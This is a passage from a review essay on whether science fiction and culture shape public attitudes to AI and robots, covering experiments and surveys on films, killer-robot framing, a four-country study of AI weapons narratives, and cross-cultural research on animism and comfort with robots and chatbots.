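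This is weaker evidence than an effect of the film on willingness would be. Only the film was randomly assigned, so the other two links are correlations. Two of the measures also overlap, because a student who says that care robots are in line with their principles has nearly said that they would use one. This path adds 0.30 but the overall effect is only 0.16, so something else in the model must have a negative effect. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it.

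The results don't support transportation as an explanation. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and how absorbed they were made no difference to the pattern. Appel and colleagues also cite David Rapp and others, who found that people use information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from realistic ones. Science fiction may therefore be less persuasive than a realistic drama with the same message.

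### Killer robots

In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published research on whether to ban autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears from films. Young and Carpenter summarized their research for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public.

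Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. They also asked everyone which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the questions about films came first.

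Cultivation theory predicts this difference between fans and others. Because Young and Carpenter themselves varied the order of the questions, the reminder probably had some effect on the fans, although a result that appears in only one part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke. Asking people whether they have seen *The Terminator* is also a much weaker prompt than showing them the film, so the experiment can't rule out that the film changed people's views when they first saw it.

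The findings still make it hard to dismiss opposition to autonomous weapons as a product of Hollywood. Opposition was widespread, including among people who watched little science fiction. When participants explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

Pictures may matter more when they match the text around them. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment that paired images of AI with different descriptions of it. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films, with text about AI getting out of control, and highest among those who saw friendly robots with text about social progress. This gives some reason to worry about newspapers'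 habit of illustrating articles on AI safety with the Terminator, although seeing a picture from a film is different from following its story.

Vivid scenarios may work best on topics where people don't yet have firm opinions. In a newer experiment, *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to produce personalized what-if scenarios that made distant policy risks feel closer. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, they moved attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. People may have had firmer opinions about science funding, since political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in those opinions as in attitudes to satellite cybersecurity, though it explained little of either.

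The experiment involved neither fiction nor AI risk. But if the same pattern holds for AI, stories would most influence people who haven't yet made up their minds. Films would then have more influence in countries where AI is still new to most people than in countries where people use it every day and argue about it.

### What science fiction fans think

Exposure studies are easier to run than experiments, and they cover years of viewing instead of one evening. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their negative attitudes to robots with a standard questionnaire.

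People who had seen more of the films had warmer attitudes (r = −0.28, where a lower score on the questionnaire means less negative). The number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all have sympathetic robots, were each weakly linked to warmer attitudes. None of the films with menacing robots had a significant link with attitudes in either direction. These results count against the idea that Hollywood has been steadily teaching its audience to fear robots.

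However, 132 of the 287 participants were not typical members of the public. They were at a Secret Cinema event in London, where people dress up and pay to see a film without knowing what it is. The film was *Blade Runner*, and the researchers had brought a robot to the event.

It's also hard to say which films are menacing. Riek and colleagues counted Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* among the films with negative portrayals, but Brewer and colleagues list its robots among the helpful or heroic ones. *Great Expectations*, a study of what people expect from social robots, handled this better by asking participants which of 16 films and series they had seen, how well they remembered them, and how positive or negative they found the main robots.

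Fans also tend to like more speculative technologies. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both, even though films and series often show mind uploading going horribly wrong. How immersed viewers felt mediated the link for making planets habitable. This is limited evidence for transportation, because people who rarely or never watched science fiction automatically scored zero for immersion, so the measure partly recorded how much people watched. Following science news also predicted support for both technologies.

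Brewer and colleagues have the best exposure data on AI itself because they questioned the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Their measure of support for AI combined views on developing it, funding research and banning it, so it covered policy as well as feelings.

In the American survey, respondents first said what came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. This share is much larger than in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, but the questions differed. In the American survey, 13% mentioned some danger or fear, and 56 people, or about 3%, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

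Science fiction viewers were more likely to mention science fiction, but no more likely to mention danger. How much science fiction people watched didn't significantly predict their support for AI in March, or how that support changed by the autumn. The second result is fairly precise. Each step up the four-step viewing scale was associated with a change of 0.02 on a five-point scale of support, with a standard error of 0.03. Even at the top of the margin of error, people who hardly ever watched science fiction and those who watched it nearly every day would differ by only about a quarter of a point.

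Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans supported AI more than people who didn't watch it (2.89 against 2.30, on a scale from 0 to 4). Among fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family supported AI less than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive, made the friendly portrayals more convincing, while people focused on the frightening ones in conversation.

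The researchers had predicted the result for news. For conversations, they had thought that talking about films could push fans in either direction, so the explanation for that result is more tentative. The combinations also raised the share of variation in support that the model explained by less than one percentage point. These results fit Pintér's (2026) literature review, which found that fiction's influence on public views of AI depends strongly on context.

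The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than two years. When Brewer and colleagues collected their data, most people knew AI from films, news and voice assistants. People now also form views of AI from personal experience.

### Why fans are a poor guide

People who like technology are more likely to choose films about it, so robot films and warm attitudes to robots could be correlated even if the films had no effect. Suppose that liking technology correlates at 0.5 with watching robot films and at 0.6 with having a warm attitude to robots (both invented figures). If nothing else connects the two, films and attitudes will correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, slightly more than Riek and colleagues found. They also note that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

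Self-selection can also hide a real effect. If people who love technology watch frightening films and become a little more worried, their enthusiasm and the added worry could cancel out, and fans of the films would look like everyone else. So a single survey that finds no difference between fans and others doesn't prove that the films have no effect.

Brewer and colleagues questioned the same people twice, which helps because it accounts for their initial views. It still doesn't prove that science fiction changed those views, since someone who is gradually becoming more interested in AI may both watch more science fiction and become more supportive of AI. Wu and Zhang found reason for this concern among Chinese students, whose existing attitudes predicted how much science fiction they consumed later.

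Comparing countries doesn't avoid the problem of self-selection either. A Japanese child in the 1960s had little say over what was on television, but broadcasters and publishers favor whatever already sells. If Japanese audiences liked friendly robots before there were many cartoons about them, the cartoons may reflect that preference more than they created it.

### Whose stories the researchers used

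Explaining differences between countries by their stories requires evidence about stories from those countries. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026), a study from India, comes closest to providing it. It surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in March 2025 and asked about Hollywood and Bollywood science fiction separately.

About 13% of the students watched Hollywood science fiction more than five times a year, compared with 5% for Bollywood. The students' favorite Hollywood film about AI was *The Terminator*. An artificial being also turns violent in their Indian favorites, which were *Ra.One*, about a video game villain who escapes into the real world, and *Robot*, the Hindi version of *Enthiran*.

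Two-thirds of the students agreed that science fiction had influenced their views of AI, though people often misjudge what has influenced them. The students worried more about unethical uses of AI (3.57 on a five-point scale) than about job losses (2.84) or AI surpassing human control (2.82). However, the scale was badly designed: 2 meant "concerned" and 3 meant "neutral", so an average of 2.8 is nearly impossible to interpret.

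Negi and colleagues had the data to check whether students who mostly watched Bollywood worried about different things from those who mostly watched Hollywood, but they report only averages for the whole group. With 151 students, most of them studying computing, the comparison would have been rough, but it would have been better evidence about the influence of local stories than anything else in the survey.

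*Perceptions of Selected Makati Science High School Students on Artificial Intelligence* (Brandes, Laud and colleagues, 2019) describes a small school project in the Philippines. The team interviewed 30 pupils, chosen from 131 according to how many films about AI they had seen. Every film on the list was from Hollywood, partly because Filipino studios had made so few. Pupils in the lowest group had seen 17 on average, and those in the highest had seen 49. Most said that films had influenced their views. The stories they discussed were largely American, and they mentioned *WALL-E* most often.

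The same is true of much of this research:

| Study | Participants | Stories | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* | 75 people | A short story | How eerie a robot seemed |
| Appel and colleagues | 56 students | An American film | Willingness to use care robots |
| Young and Carpenter, in Good Authority | 1,000 Americans | Popular Hollywood films and series | Views on autonomous weapons |
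| Riek and colleagues | 287 people, 63% of them British or American | 12 robot films, mostly from Hollywood | Negative attitudes to robots |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,936 Americans | Science fiction in general | Support for AI |
| Wu and Zhang, in Dolan | About 2,600 people in China | Short stories and science fiction in general | Awe and identification with humanity |
| Negi and colleagues | 151 Indian students | Hollywood and Bollywood films | Worry about misuse, jobs and loss of control |
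| Brandes and colleagues | 30 Filipino pupils | Hollywood films | Views of AI |

Only Negi and colleagues asked specifically about non-Western films. None of the experiments gave people a well-known non-Western story about AI, such as an episode of *Astro Boy*, and then measured how much they worried about AI. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that such stories make people less afraid of AI or change what they fear about it.

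### What people can imagine

Fiction might also affect what people can imagine, whether or not it changes what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or engineering. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of likelihood, and asked separately what the students expected to happen.

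Students easily described bad futures with AI, including wars against machines, robot dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one answered that it would be like *The Matrix*. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, mentioning better hospitals, better schools and more security. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap", which they think could make it harder for the public to discuss what it wants from AI.

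Most students didn't expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might. This partly agrees with earlier British research on biotechnology by Jenny Kitzinger, who found that most people did not treat science fiction films as simple forecasts. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, so its images had evidently reached people who don't seek it out. That makes exposure harder to measure, because someone who has never watched *The Terminator* may still know what it's about.

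The interviews can't show that films caused the gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than a society where things go well, whatever films people have seen. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to interview people who grew up with different stories.

Japan would be a better place to test the effect of stories than Hungary, where the films the students mentioned were mostly American. If Japanese students who grew up with *Doraemon* could describe a good future with robots in as much detail as a bad one, that would suggest that stories make a difference. If they struggled as much as the students in Budapest, Hollywood would be a less convincing explanation.

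## A survey of four countries on stories and the regulation of AI weapons

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) is the study that comes closest to comparing the influence of stories across countries. Bode, Huelss and colleagues asked people in France, India, Japan and the United States which stories about AI in war they knew and whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating AI weapons, meaning weapons that use AI to choose or attack targets.

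### Ten questions in four minutes

The polling company YouGov ran the survey online in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. It questioned 508 adults in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. The survey had ten questions, half of them open-ended, and most people finished in three or four minutes.

Bode and colleagues originally planned to compare China, Japan, Russia and the United States, but they replaced China and Russia with France and India because YouGov didn't get legal approval from the Chinese and Russian authorities. France and India both invest heavily in AI and take part in international talks on autonomous weapons. The United States and India oppose a new treaty on these weapons, while France is more moderate. Japan at first waited but now sides with the United States.

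Bode and colleagues took four of Cave and Dihal's eight narratives and rewrote them to fit weapons:

- **Dominance:** AI can produce smarter weapons, which can attack the people who made them or protect them.
- **Uprising:** AI could produce a malevolent superintelligence that overthrows its creators.
- **Alienation:** AI raises questions about what it means to be human, and whether machines can learn it.
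- **Gratification:** AI can give people companionship, including friendship, service and guardianship.

The new wording brings Uprising much closer to *The Terminator* than the milder wording of the British survey did. Alienation is now a philosophical question, whereas the British version was about preferring AI's company to other people's. Dominance hardly has a plot, and someone who had never seen a science fiction film could have recognized it from news about drones.

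Respondents had also just been thinking about Hollywood, because earlier in the questionnaire they ticked which of 15 films and series they had seen, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Westworld*, and said whether these seemed universal or particularly Western. The researchers could have used those answers to compare people who had seen many of the films with those who had seen few, but the article covers only the last five questions, so it doesn't include this comparison.

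Bode and colleagues call their method interpretive. They sorted the open answers into themes and read them as respondents' ways of making sense of AI weapons. They ran no statistical tests and say they don't aim to generalize or identify causes. With about 500 people per country, even random samples could differ by up to roughly six percentage points by chance.

### The stories people knew

Dominance was the best-known narrative in all four countries, and gratification was the least known. In India, 395 of the 510 respondents knew the dominance narrative and 292 knew gratification, according to Bode and Shimona Mohan's chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Japanese respondents chose "unsure" far more often than those in the other three countries, and 48% of them did so for gratification.

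Respondents then chose the narrative that had influenced their thinking most. Dominance came first everywhere, followed by uprising in every country except Japan. In Japan, 34% said that none of the four had influenced them, compared with 9% in India. (The later chapter on India gives 5%, apparently for the same question.)

The 34% might mean that Hollywood's usual plot has had less effect on the Japanese, but it may reflect how people answer questionnaires as much as the influence of films. The question offered only the four narratives and "none of them", with no "unsure" option. Many Japanese respondents chose "unsure" when other questions offered it, so some probably chose "none" here for lack of a better option. Bode and colleagues also cite research suggesting that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers in polls.

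### Home films and home politics

The next question was whether the four narratives left out anything important that respondents had come across in their own country's popular media. Bode and colleagues report that more than a quarter of Indians named particular works, mostly Indian films. That may mean more than a quarter of those who wrote something substantive, which only 39% of Indians did. According to the chapter on India, no single theme dominated their answers.

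The films respondents named most were *Robot* (*Enthiran*), its sequel *2.0*, and *Ra.One*. Bode and Mohan point out that *Ra.One* mixes a Frankenstein plot with Hindu epic. Its villain's name sounds like Raavan, the demon king of the *Ramayana*, and its hero's name, G.One, sounds like *jeevan*, the Hindi word for life. A few respondents mentioned the *Mahabharata*, another epic. Bode and Mohan presume they were thinking of weapons such as Krishna's discus, which finds its target and then returns to him.

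The question's wording encouraged people in every country to name films from home. Yet Japanese respondents mostly mentioned genres, such as anime, and no French respondent named a French story about AI weapons, though some quoted a line attributed to the Renaissance writer Rabelais, that science without conscience ruins the soul. So Indians seem to have local stories about dangerous machines in mind, and those stories are about as violent as Hollywood's.

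Yet Indian respondents wrote more favorably about military AI than those from the other three countries, often saying that it would protect soldiers. Bode and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 56% of Indians supported autonomous weapons and 59% of Japanese opposed them. India's support is some evidence against the idea that films about murderous robots turn audiences against AI weapons, though support might have been even higher without the films. Bode and Mohan suggest that India's conflicts with its neighbors and frequent news of border skirmishes also influenced opinion.

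The Japanese answers fit just as poorly with the idea that friendly fictional robots make people relaxed about AI. Only one Japanese answer to this question was positive about AI weapons. Other respondents said that there should be no war at all or mentioned the country's pacifist constitution, reasons that have more to do with Japan's history than with its comics. Bode and colleagues conclude that people who are comfortable with robots at home or at work aren't necessarily comfortable with them as weapons.

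### Influenced, but unable to say how

In the last two questions, respondents said whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate these weapons, and then explained their answer.

| Country | Had popular culture influenced their views on regulation? | Answered "I don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| India | 57% yes | 50% |
| United States | 51% yes | 42% |
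| France | 39% yes | 58% |
| Japan | 51% unsure | 76% |

The gap between India and the United States could be due to chance, but the gap between India and France is too large to be. According to the article's conclusion, "most" respondents in France, India and the United States reported being influenced, but the article's own figures contradict this for France.

The explanations are much weaker evidence of influence than the figures in the first column. In India, another 15% gave invalid answers, including text copied from websites and some that seemed to come from a chatbot. That leaves at most 35% with a usable answer. Even if everyone in that 35% had said yes to the first question, at least 22% of the Indian sample said that popular culture had influenced them but gave no usable explanation of how.

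A person who answered "I don't know" may still have been right about being influenced. The question came last in a short online survey, and some people probably didn't want to type. Those who had answered "no" or "unsure" also had little to explain, which accounts for much of the Japanese figure.

Even people who wrote something often left out popular culture, and many simply said that AI needed rules. Others did connect popular culture to regulation. One French respondent explained in unusual detail that the Swedish television series *Real Humans* had shown them why laws were needed to control abuses of AI. Some Japanese respondents dismissed popular culture as fantasy but still wanted regulation.

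### The trouble with asking people what influenced them

Hardly anyone can know whether films changed their views, especially films they saw as children, because they would have to know what they would think if they had never seen them.

People also tend to use questions about influence to express opinions they already hold. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) discusses a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate in Alabama. When pollsters asked whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Moore made voters more or less likely to support him, 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock think these voters mostly meant that they supported him anyway.

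To test this, Graham and Coppock let some people state their opinion before asking how a piece of information had changed it. In one case, they told Democrats about a disputed accusation against a candidate. Of those asked directly about the change, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to vote for him, compared with 63% of those who could give their opinion first. Each group had only about 50 people, but the pattern held more widely. Graham and Coppock also compared such answers with the results of randomized experiments. In 12 of 20 comparisons, a figure confirmed in the paper's *Errata*, the answers indicated an effect in the wrong direction.

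Bode and colleagues instead asked whether popular culture had influenced people at all, not whether it made them more or less supportive of regulation. Someone who feels strongly that governments should regulate AI weapons might still answer "yes" to register that view. With this wording, a "yes" also doesn't show the direction of the influence. A person whom *The Terminator* frightened into wanting a ban and a person whom *WALL-E* reassured would give the same answer.

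Neither of the two questions on regulation directly asked respondents whether they supported or opposed it. The finding that most people favored it comes from the open-ended answers of the minority who wrote something substantive.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present opinion, then asking what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. This method did better in their comparisons, getting the direction wrong in only 3 of 20. In 2019 they used it to ask Americans how Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine had affected their support for impeaching him, and the average reported change was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. But it is much easier to imagine not having heard one piece of news than a life without science fiction. Even at its best, the method measures people's beliefs about what influences them.

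Bode and colleagues acknowledge that their questions demanded a lot of self-examination from respondents, and say they can't make firm judgments about how far popular culture affects attitudes to regulation. They suggest that the image of the Terminator may matter less than people assume, because many respondents worried about malicious people or unreliable machines instead. That is a reasonable reading of the open answers, although respondents who fear malicious people may also have learned to fear AI from a film.

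### Who answered in India

Bode and colleagues describe all four samples as representative, but the Indian questionnaire was in English, which excludes most Indians. Bode and Mohan concede that some respondents, from a tiny urban and English-educated middle and upper class, may see themselves as part of the English-speaking West. YouGov says the Indian sample in a separate December 2024 survey also represented only the urban population.

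Surveying Indians in English weakens one of the study's main findings, that narratives from English-language popular culture are well known in India. Indians who are comfortable answering questions in English are the most likely to have watched Hollywood films in English. A survey in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali might find that fewer people know the uprising narrative, or that they know it from *Enthiran* rather than *The Terminator*. It would also reach people with lower incomes and less experience of AI, whose views may differ for those reasons alone.

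An agency translated the questionnaire into Japanese and the answers back into English, and the researchers sorted the translated answers into themes. This process may also have caused some of the vagueness in the Japanese answers.

### Britain in 2019, nine countries in 2026

In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, uprising was better known than dominance. The contrast with the French results probably comes from the surveys' different topics, not from differences in the films people watch. Bode and colleagues asked about stories of AI in war, where smarter weapons are the obvious subject, while the British survey was about AI in general.

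Cave and colleagues also asked how likely each narrative was to come true. They found that 42% thought dominance was likely and 7% thought it unlikely, compared with 30% and 16% for uprising. They didn't ask what had given people these ideas, and recommended that other researchers find out.

In Britain, men were more likely than women to have heard of the idea of an AI uprising (48% against 39%), which Cave and colleagues link to science fiction's long history of catering to teenage boys. People with higher incomes and more education were also more likely to know the idea than people with less of both (47% against 39%). The researchers found this surprising because British tabloids so often print pictures of the Terminator. If those pictures had done much to spread the idea, the gap would probably be smaller or reversed.

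A more recent survey covers more countries but has no questions about fiction. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, including China, France and the United States but not India or Japan. Respondents answered in their local languages and rated six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country found the last use the least acceptable.

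The best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI in general is beneficial, followed by favoring the use of military force. People who saw more risks in AI, including job losses and threats to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive after controlling for other views, though the researchers had expected them to be less so. They may have thought their country needed such weapons to keep up with its rivals. If so, a film that made people more afraid of AI could also make them more supportive of their own army having it.

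## Does animism make people in Japan and East Asia more at ease with machines?

The Japanese respondents in the four-country survey were not especially favorable toward AI weapons. But people who say that Japan is at ease with machines usually mean gentler ones, such as robot pets, and they often explain the attitude by religion rather than cartoons. Joi Ito, for example, traced it to Shinto. Psychologists have since turned that idea into a theory that surveys can test. It concerns animism, the belief or habit of treating objects, places and animals as having spirit or mind.

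### The case for a religious cause

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners do, citing history, religion and exposure.

They start from the view that early societies in both regions were probably animist, and that their traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. Buddhism and Shinto went on teaching that people share the world with other spirits and forces, while Western thinkers came to insist that humans are exceptional. Medieval Christians ranked everything in a "great chain of being", with rocks at the bottom, then plants, animals, people, angels and God. More secular thinkers later put people at the center.

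On this account, a Westerner sees a humanlike robot as an outsider that might take people's jobs and their claim to be special. Someone who grew up with the idea that spirits live in mountains and old tools feels less threatened, because they see a robot as one more inhabitant of the world.

One objection is that few Japanese people now believe in Shinto literally. Yam and colleagues answer that a culture's history can keep shaping how people think after their beliefs fade. They cite research in China which found that people from traditional rice-growing regions still think differently from people in wheat-growing ones. They also note that more than 80% of Japanese people still take part in some Shinto practices, and that a 400-year-old temple in Kyoto has a robot, Mindar, that delivers sermons.

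The third explanation is exposure to robots, both real and fictional. East Asia has more robots than Europe or America, and the robots on Japanese children's television are friendlier. Yam and colleagues think that animist beliefs probably encouraged these friendly stories, and that new audiences then learned a friendly attitude toward robots from them.

The role of exposure to robots is the loosest part of the theory. Yam and colleagues cite a study in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did, perhaps because Germans had seen fewer of them. But to explain findings that Japanese people are no keener on robots than Westerners, they suggest that Japanese people may have been disappointed by their experience with robots. If familiarity can lead to either liking or disappointment, it can explain almost any result. Yam and colleagues acknowledge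 that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested.

### What the early surveys found

Research from two decades ago already found little support for the stereotype that Japanese people are more at ease with robots. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-statement questionnaire on negative attitudes to interacting with robots, to their influence on society, and to emotions in dealing with them. Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, while the Japanese were particularly concerned about the emotional side.

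Americans were slightly less negative than the Japanese about interacting with robots (1.49 versus 1.75 on a five-point scale, where a higher score is more negative), but the difference was not statistically significant. The Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans (2.10) and the Chinese (2.17). The Chinese were also significantly more negative than the Americans, which doesn't fit the theory that East Asians as a whole are more at ease with machines. About half the participants, including 60% of the Japanese and 63% of the Americans, came from online fan communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so neither group resembled the public.

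MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared academics at a Japanese and an American university. They argued very forcefully, on religious grounds, that an android double of a person would not threaten a Japanese sense of self as it would a Judeo-Christian one, but their results supported this much less strongly.

The study used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories share a key. Someone who associates robots with weapons will sort faster when robots and weapons share a key. Both groups of academics associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and both had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots. The Japanese academics showed both patterns despite having much more experience with robots.

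However, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* that the Japanese academics did express warmer feelings toward robots when MacDorman and colleagues asked them directly. Diana and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Japanese and Dutch participants. Of the 669 people they recruited, 320 completed both a questionnaire and the association tests. The Japanese were more positive about robots on the questionnaire, but both groups moderately preferred humans on the association tests, to a similar degree.

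One possible reason is that people who are unsure of their own attitude repeat the popular view, and many Japanese people believe their country is robot-friendly. But the questionnaires may also be accurate, and a difference of a fraction of a second in a sorting task may be weak evidence of how someone would treat a robot.

### Robots that look like people

Part of the disagreement comes from asking about robots in general. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) ran three experiments in which Americans and Japanese people saw a picture and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel. They reversed the ratings to get a comfort score from 0 to 10.

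The second experiment had 393 participants in four groups. One group saw Kuri, a simple home robot, and another saw Nadine, an android that a roboticist had built to look like herself. The other two groups saw a photograph of the roboticist, labeled as a human for one group and as a robot for the other.

| What participants saw | Americans' comfort | Japanese participants' comfort |
|---|---|---|
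| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| The roboticist, labeled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| The roboticist, labeled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |

The Japanese were clearly more comfortable than the Americans with the two very humanlike machines, but not with Kuri. In the first experiment, Americans were more comfortable with the simple robots, though the Japanese participants had to answer in English. These results support a narrow version of the theory. Americans seem to dislike machines that blur the line between people and things, as we would expect if they believe in human exceptionalism. The results don't support the broader claim that the Japanese love robots.

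The third experiment tested reactions to a robot's mind rather than its looks. Americans were less comfortable with a customer service robot when it was described as able to understand and express emotions (5.86, against 6.78 otherwise). Japanese participants were somewhat more comfortable with the emotional version (5.64 against 5.02), but no more comfortable with it than Americans were.

Castelo and Sarvary also asked whether robots have souls. On a scale from 0 to 10, Japanese participants averaged 2.93 and Americans 0.71. The difference is large, but an average below 3 suggests that few of the Japanese participants firmly believed robots have souls.

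Exposure doesn't explain these results well. In the second experiment, Japanese participants reported seeing robots in the news media less often than Americans did, and they hadn't met more of them in real life. How lifelike people considered robots predicted their comfort, but familiarity did not. Nationality still made a difference after Castelo and Sarvary controlled for these factors.

Other methods can give the opposite result. *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan* (Kamide and Arai, 2017) used a written story and varied how many human traits the robot had. Americans reported more comfort than Japanese participants did. Reading that a robot is curious or friendly is different from looking at Nadine, so how researchers present a robot may matter as much as where the participants live.

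### A stranger or a chatbot

The experiments on robots came before most people had talked to a capable AI. In 2025, psychologists in Canada published two studies, with 1,659 participants in total, on how people feel about bonding with a chatbot.

The first study involved 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent. They rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups rated the chatbot lowest, but the gap between stranger and chatbot was 0.23 standard deviations among students of East Asian descent and 0.99 among those of European descent.

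The students then read a text conversation between a participant and either a chatbot or another person. The words were identical in both versions, and the participant reported a strong emotional connection and could imagine a lasting friendship. Both groups approved less when the friend was a chatbot, but the drop was smaller among East Asian students, who were also less unnerved by the difference.

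In the second study, the psychologists surveyed 984 adults in the United States, Japan and China in their own languages. Americans expected to enjoy talking to a stranger more than to a chatbot, while the Chinese expected the reverse. The Japanese also rated chatbots more favorably, relative to people, than Americans did. When participants read about someone else's new friendship, the Japanese approved more than the Americans did, whether the friend was a person or a chatbot. But both groups approved less when the friend was a chatbot, and by a similar amount. The Chinese approved of friendship with a chatbot nearly as much as friendship with a person.

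People in China were the most at ease with chatbots, and Shinto can't be the reason there. The psychologists suggest that people in China may be more used to social chatbots. One of these, Xiaoice, has had more than 600 million registered users since 2014.

The first study found little support for animism as an explanation. East Asian students were warmer toward chatbots than European students but scored no higher on animism. They did score higher on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human thoughts and feelings to things that aren't human, but this didn't significantly account for the difference in how much the two groups expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot. Only a question about whether the average robot has consciousness did, and the psychologists picked it out afterwards. It accounted for 0.06 points of a difference of about 0.55, or roughly 11%.

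A new eight-question measure of how much people anthropomorphize technology worked better in the second study. Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher than Americans, and this explained part of the difference in how much they expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot. Anthropomorphism still explained part of the difference after the psychologists controlled for exposure to advanced technology. But they measured exposure with one question, on which the Japanese and the Americans didn't differ, so exposure could hardly have explained a difference between those two countries. The psychologists conclude that the cultural differences stemmed mainly from anthropomorphism, but the first study doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

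### What a mediator can show

Researchers call a variable that seems to carry an effect in this way a mediator. Suppose people in one country rate their comfort with chatbots one point higher on a seven-point scale than people in another, and also score 0.8 points higher on anthropomorphism. Suppose too that within each country, people who score one point higher on anthropomorphism are 0.5 points more comfortable with chatbots. Anthropomorphism then accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points of the one-point difference, which leaves 0.6 for other causes.

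This calculation assumes that anthropomorphism comes before people's attitudes to chatbots. But the same figures could arise if people who enjoy chatbots gradually start to see minds in them, or if companies in the first country sell chatbots with names, faces and moods. The Canadian psychologists accept that anthropomorphism and attitudes may influence each other, and recommend experiments that change how much people anthropomorphize and then measure their attitudes.

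The calculation also doesn't show where the anthropomorphism came from. To attribute it to fiction, researchers would have to measure how much stories increase anthropomorphism. Suppose that growing up with friendly robot cartoons raised people's anthropomorphism by 0.1 points. Even if everyone in the first country had watched them and nobody in the second had, the cartoons would account for only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points of comfort, a twentieth of the difference. The chatbot studies didn't ask what stories people grew up with, so their results are consistent with a religious cause, a fictional one or neither.

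A mediator can explain a difference between groups only if it also differs between them, and animism doesn't always. For *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked 3,781 people in Japan and the United States how acceptable it was to mistreat robots, for example by repeatedly firing a pellet gun at one in the woods. Japanese participants objected more, by 0.54 standard deviations, but the two countries didn't differ significantly in animistic habits, anthropomorphism, or exposure to robots and media about them. In the invented example, the 0.8 would become zero, and anthropomorphism would explain none of the difference.

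Animism may still affect how people think robots should be treated. Japanese participants with more animistic habits objected more to harming robots, while Americans with more of these habits objected slightly less. Feeling attached to objects may lead people to different conclusions depending on what else they believe.

Ikari and colleagues think the main cause of the difference was anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the center of the world and matter most. Americans scored higher on it, and those who scored highest showed less concern for robots. This is better evidence for what Yam and colleagues' theory says about the West than for what it says about Eastern animism. But Ikari and colleagues wanted a scale that would work in both countries, so they left out questions about divinity in nature, which were too close to Shinto. This may have excluded the kind of animism that the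 theory is about.

### Who takes advantage of a machine

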